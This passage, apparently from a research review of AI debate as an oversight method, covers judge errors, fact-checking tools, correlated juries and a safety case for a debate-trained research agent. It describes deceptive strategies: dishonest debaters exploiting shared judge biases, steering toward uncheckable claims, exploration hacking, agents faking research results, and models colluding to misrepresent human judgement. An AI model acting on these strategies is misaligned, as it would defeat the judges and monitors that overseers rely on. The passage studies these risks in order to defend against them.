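One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened the economy of a country called the Ossene Compact. The right answer was "strengthened", because the blockade forced the country to develop iron smelting, and it eventually produced more iron than it had previously produced bronze. The dishonest debater also mentioned the forced switch to iron, but presented it as a costly emergency.

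If a judge checked whether the blockade had forced the switch, the tool would confirm that it had. Since both sides relied on this fact, confirming it would give the judge no reason to favor either. A judge might still give the dishonest debater credit for saying something true. Mistakes of this kind accounted for about 80% of the debates that the smaller judge got right without the tool and wrong with it.

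About 60% of the larger judge's new errors occurred because the checker rejected a true or mostly true claim by the honest debater. In one debate, the checker assessed whether an institution had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description said that the institution had paid but didn't mention whether there was a dispute. The checker answered "no" when it should have answered "not addressed", which made the honest debater look unreliable.

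The larger judge's decline after one or two checks is probably too big to be due to chance. The smaller judge's results are less certain, especially with one or five checks. The perfect score with 20 checks comes from only 39 debates. If the true failure rate were still 5.3%, a sample of that size would contain no failures about 12% of the time.

A better checker could prevent the second kind of mistake but not the first, because the judge would still have to choose relevant claims to check. *Confirmation bias* also found that looking things up can make people more confident in wrong answers.

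A trained debater might deliberately steer the debate toward claims the tool can't check. Suppose it makes nine true statements that the tool can check and one false inference that no text can confirm or refute. Every statement the judge checks with the tool will be correct, so the judge may trust the inference too. The experiment didn't test this strategy, because the debaters had finished speaking before the judge chose what to check and hadn't trained against the tool.

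It might be safer to let the opponent choose which claims to check. The opponent is more likely to know where the lie is, which is the advantage debate is supposed to provide. But the opponent still couldn't use the tool to expose a false inference, and would have to explain the error to the judge.

### Checklists for the judge

The judge could fill out a checklist recording which claims have verified support and whether each side answered the other's main objection. The aim would be to make the judge more attentive and less swayed by style. There appears to be no controlled test of such a checklist in a debate.

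The closest evidence isn't encouraging. In Elasky and colleagues' programming debates, removing the checking instructions made little difference to the larger Qwen judge. In *Confirmation bias*, suggestions about what to check didn't help people, although that study had no opposing debater.

Showing judges examples may work better than telling them how to reason. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy rose by about six percentage points when Khan and colleagues showed it a few earlier debates with the right verdicts. GPT-3.5 didn't benefit from this, but it improved after training on the right verdicts for 569 examples from human debates. Training it to imitate people's written reasoning made it worse. Both successful methods require debates with known answers, and a judge that learns from easy cases may not do well on harder ones.

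With a fixed checklist, debaters would also know exactly what they had to satisfy, so a dishonest debater might learn to appear to satisfy it. An honest debater might use part of its limited space to meet requirements that don't matter to the question. Elasky and colleagues instead propose an audit before use to confirm that the critic is a better classifier than the judge and that the judge checks the critic's claims.

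### Which rules have evidence behind them

| Rule | Tactic it targets | Evidence about the rule itself | Cost to the honest side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked quotations | Invented evidence | Higher accuracy with an AI judge | Can't use knowledge that has no quotable source |
| One proven lie loses | Gish gallops, invented facts | No comparison | An honest mistake or false accusation can decide the debate |
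| Narrowing to one claim | Evasion | Trial and error in human debates | Lost context, and no defence against flaws it can't find |
| Cross-examination | Shifting definitions | Promising examples, no comparison | The opponent can select its worst answer |
| Scoring probabilities | False certainty | Mathematical argument | Depends on the judge settling the claim correctly |
| Judge's questions | Omission and evasion | No gain for people, lower accuracy for AI judges | Reveal the judge's beliefs to the liar |
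| Simultaneous speeches, swapped positions | Advantage from speaking order | No clear effect of simultaneous speech on accuracy | Has to wait to reply |
| Length limits | Gish gallops, padding | Preliminary training runs without limits failed | Less room to explain |
| Critic may agree | Forced or invented objections | Tested only as part of a larger procedure | Shared mistakes go unchallenged |
| Fact-checking tool | Invented facts | Lower accuracy for one AI judge with few checks | A faulty check can discredit a true claim |
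| Checklist | Inattention, style | No direct test in debate | Uses space on irrelevant requirements |

Researchers have run controlled comparisons of machine-checked quotations, questions from the judge, simultaneous speeches and fact-checking tools. Only the quotations clearly improved accuracy, and they require a text that the judge can trust. The evidence for length limits is less controlled because it comes from preliminary training runs. The case for the other rules rests on argument and their designers' experience. Two of these rules, narrowing and cross-examination, are supposed to stop a dishonest debater from escaping refutation.

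## How many errors by the judge can oversight tolerate?

Judges will make some errors under any debate rules, so training has to work despite them. How many errors it can tolerate depends mainly on whether they follow a pattern that debaters can learn to exploit.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a noisy judge accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, whatever the question. It is wrong 40% of the time, but a right answer still earns 0.2 more reward on average than a wrong one. With enough debates, training can learn from that difference. For the same reason, a neural network can learn to recognise handwritten digits from labels that are mostly wrong, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any single wrong one.

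A biased judge accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones on most questions, but these rates are reversed on one question in twenty. Overall, it is right about 90% of the time. On the questions where it is biased, a wrong answer earns 0.9 more reward on average than a right one, so more training makes the model give the wrong answer more reliably. With perfect training, the noisy judge would produce a model that is always right, while the biased judge would produce one that is wrong on 5% of questions. We therefore can't infer how many errors the trained system will make from the judge's overall accuracy.

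### When judges make the same mistake

Designers can reduce random errors by using several judges. If 15 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 79% of the time. But if a shared bias leaves each of them right only 40% of the time on some class of questions, the majority is right on about 21% of those. Adding judges makes the majority even less accurate on that class. With 101 judges, the majority would be right about 98% of the time on ordinary questions and 2% on the biased class.

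Average accuracy over all questions can hide the problem. If the biased class makes up a tenth of the questions, the 15-judge majority is still right about 73% of the time. A debater who learned to move every dispute into that class would reduce that accuracy to 21% without any change in the judges.

Persuasion can lead many judges into the same error, because judges who read the same debate all meet the same misleading argument, whereas judges working alone may go wrong for different reasons. Suppose each of 15 judges would be right 55% of the time, and a misleading speech lowers this by 8.6 points, to about 46%. That is the average shift Liu and colleagues measured for manipulated arguments. The accuracy of the judges' majority vote falls much further, from 65% to 39%.

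Convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the task, as Kenton and colleagues observe, so training tends to find arguments that convince the judge without solving the task. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper about AI systems that do safety research, warns that optimisation concentrates the systems' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. It adds that AI outputs may be more correlated than human ones because the systems share weights, data and training processes. A panel of similar AI judges could therefore be much less independent than its size suggests. The extreme case is a model that judges its own answers. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that training on such verdicts fails because they don't track correctness when the judge has no reference answer.

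### A safety case built on debate

In a safety case, developers set out step by step their reasons and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is safe. UK AISI's 2025 sketch of a safety case for a debate-trained system shows where the judge's errors would matter.

The sketch describes a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The argument that this setup is safe has four main claims.

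1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, so that it has reached an approximate equilibrium.
2. At that equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, its error rate stays below a higher limit, ε, because developers keep training it on debates about its work.
4. An error rate of ε isn't enough to cause an unacceptable outcome.

Claim 1 fails if the agent avoids trying certain winning arguments so that training can't reinforce them, which is called exploration hacking. Nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out. Ruling it out would also help little if the judge were badly biased, because a debater that explores thoroughly is more likely to find the bias.

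The judge's accuracy matters for claim 2. Developers can't check all the agent's answers directly, so the sketch compares them with the results of an imaginary full debate, in which judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. The real debate has to reproduce those results efficiently, and they have to be mostly true. UK AISI expects random errors by the judges to cancel out during training, but systematic error has to stay within some limit.

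The sketch assumes that an AI model will imitate human judges. Developers would therefore have to limit both the errors people make and the model's errors in imitating them. Trial debates could measure human error in fields with known answers, such as mathematics, but people may make different mistakes elsewhere. Where nobody knows the answers, researchers could check for known biases but might miss others. The model could also deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Tests might show that a weak model can't do this, but UK AISI isn't sure the same argument would work for a more capable one.

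The sketch leaves open how much systematic error is acceptable. UK AISI expects that securing good human input will be one of the hardest parts of the safety case, and considers the overall argument weak with current techniques.

### Why a single error must do little harm

Claim 4 depends on a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage before developers retrain the system. UK AISI treats each error the judge misses as having the worst possible result, then asks how many bad actions sabotage would require.

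As an invented example, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and 1% of them are bad, an average of ten per run. Suppose also that errors are independent. If sabotage takes 50 bad actions, it will almost never succeed. If one is enough, nearly every run will contain one.

Independence is a strong assumption, however. The average would also be ten if the agent behaved perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the agent to coordinate errors across runs, but doesn't prevent errors from clustering within a single run.

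Developers would also check the final paper with several separate debates and use it only if it passed them all. If each debate had an independent 20% chance of missing a flaw, three debates would all miss it 0.8% of the time. But if all the judges shared a bias that made them miss the flaw, the extra debates might add almost no protection.

A low average error rate offers little reassurance in a high-stakes setting, where one bad action could be disastrous and retraining afterwards would be too late. Research may also have higher stakes than it seems, because developers may use it to decide whether a more powerful system is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that developers could combine individually correct results into an overconfident safety assessment. A forum version of the paper adds that debate may not work for such research because debate lacks a good way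 to combine correlated evidence, such as studies that rely on the same faulty data.

### Allowing for errors in unknown places

Hilton and Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, propose a way to strengthen debate without knowing which questions people get wrong. They assume only that people get at most a small share wrong, say 1%.

In the protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob can choose up to 1% of the questions and replace the human answers to them with any answers he likes. This lets an honest Bob correct the human errors that Alice is exploiting, but it also lets a dishonest Bob replace correct answers with wrong ones, so Alice needs an argument that doesn't depend on every answer being right.

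Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions, so Bob can replace ten answers. If Alice's case rests on a single answer, Bob replaces it and wins. If people would support her on 25 points and she needs only a majority of them, she still wins, because 15 remain after Bob replaces ten. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win only if she has an argument that withstands the permitted share of errors.

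The protocol therefore gives up some true answers in exchange for protection against false ones. A commenter on the post pointed out that this loss could be very large, because one debate may involve only a tiny fraction of all possible questions. If there were a million questions in the example, Bob could replace 10,000 answers, including all 25 that Alice needs.

Developers could instead count errors only among the questions that trained debaters put to people. They can observe these questions, but the debaters may have steered toward unusual ones that people get wrong far more than 1% of the time. A low human error rate on everyday questions is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low in a debate.

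Bob's set of questions would also be too large to write down. Hilton and Irving suggest saving a copy of Bob, as in cross-examination, and asking it about each question that comes up. Developers could test the copy on a sample of other questions to check that it didn't reject too many. But the copy would have to work out much of its strategy in advance, and the post doesn't solve that problem.

Deciding what error rate to allow is also difficult. One reply to the post suggests estimating it by comparing people's usual answers with those of larger, more expert teams with more time. Alternatively, developers could raise the permitted error rate until it began to obstruct useful work, then lower it slightly. That would show how much protection they could have without that obstruction, but not how often people were wrong.

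### Better judgement and more varied juries

Designers can also try to reduce the judge's errors. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists biased judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision, along with others such as limited attention and expertise. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda asks whether developers could get better training signals by giving more weight to confident raters, pooling several people's judgements, or letting raters discuss a case or take longer over it. It also calls for experiments on how well people use AI assistants, since they may ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

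Giving more weight to confident judges helps only if they are right more often, and a persuasive falsehood could make people both confident and wrong. The agenda also calls for testing debate protocols, including prover-estimator debate, with human participants, and for experiments on whether small changes in the inputs alter the outcome.

According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by a judge could let dishonest debaters win, and proposes that diverse juries might reduce this risk.

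An invented example shows why diversity could help. Suppose a jury has three groups of five judges, and each group has a different bias. Each judge is normally right 60% of the time, but only 40% on questions that trigger their group's bias. If a question triggers one group's bias, the majority of all 15 is right about 61% of the time, compared with 21% if everyone shares the bias. If it triggers the biases of two groups, the majority's accuracy falls to 39%. A dishonest debater would therefore look for arguments that mislead two groups at once. Diversity makes such arguments harder to find, but doesn't rule them out.

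The jury proposal leaves open how to use jurors' confidence, how diverse jurors should be, whether they should deliberate, and whether people and AI models should serve together. It also predicts that larger juries won't help if the jurors share a bias, which fits Carro and colleagues' finding that seven AI judges were not significantly more accurate than three. But the debaters in that study defended assigned claims, so its results describe average performance. Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider it crucial that a jury also withstand the worst claims a debater could lead it to.

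### What would show that a judge is good enough?

Researchers would need to train debaters against the judge, then test the judge on the claims those debaters choose, because average accuracy on a random sample of debates wouldn't be enough. For each type of question, they could check whether right answers still earned more reward than wrong ones. If there were several judges, researchers would also need to measure how often the judges made the same mistake. If an AI model imitated human judges, its verdicts would have to match theirs on these debates as well as on easier ones.

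These tests require questions with known answers, or expensive investigations by experts. Rare errors also take many tests to find. If a system answered 300 independently chosen questions correctly, researchers could be about 95% confident that its error rate on such questions was below 1%. To show with the same confidence that it was below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row. This strict standard applies to the trained system's answers, because the safety case limits how often those can be wrong. The judge's individual verdicts can be much less reliable, as long as their errors don't consistently reward falsehood.

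Other safeguards can catch some of the errors that remain. In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plans, Shah and colleagues describe two lines of defence against AI systems whose goals differ from what their developers intended. The first is to train a well-behaved model, and debate is one way to give it better feedback. The second is security measures, such as monitoring the system and restricting its access, which should limit the harm if training fails. UK AISI similarly suggests combining debate with independent evidence, including tests that tempt a system to misbehave and studies of its internal workings.

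These safeguards let developers tolerate more errors by the judge only if they fail in different cases from the judge. Suppose debate training fails to prevent 5% of potential harmful actions, and a monitor misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both fail in 0.5% of cases. If the monitor has the same blind spots as the judge, both could fail in as many as 5%.
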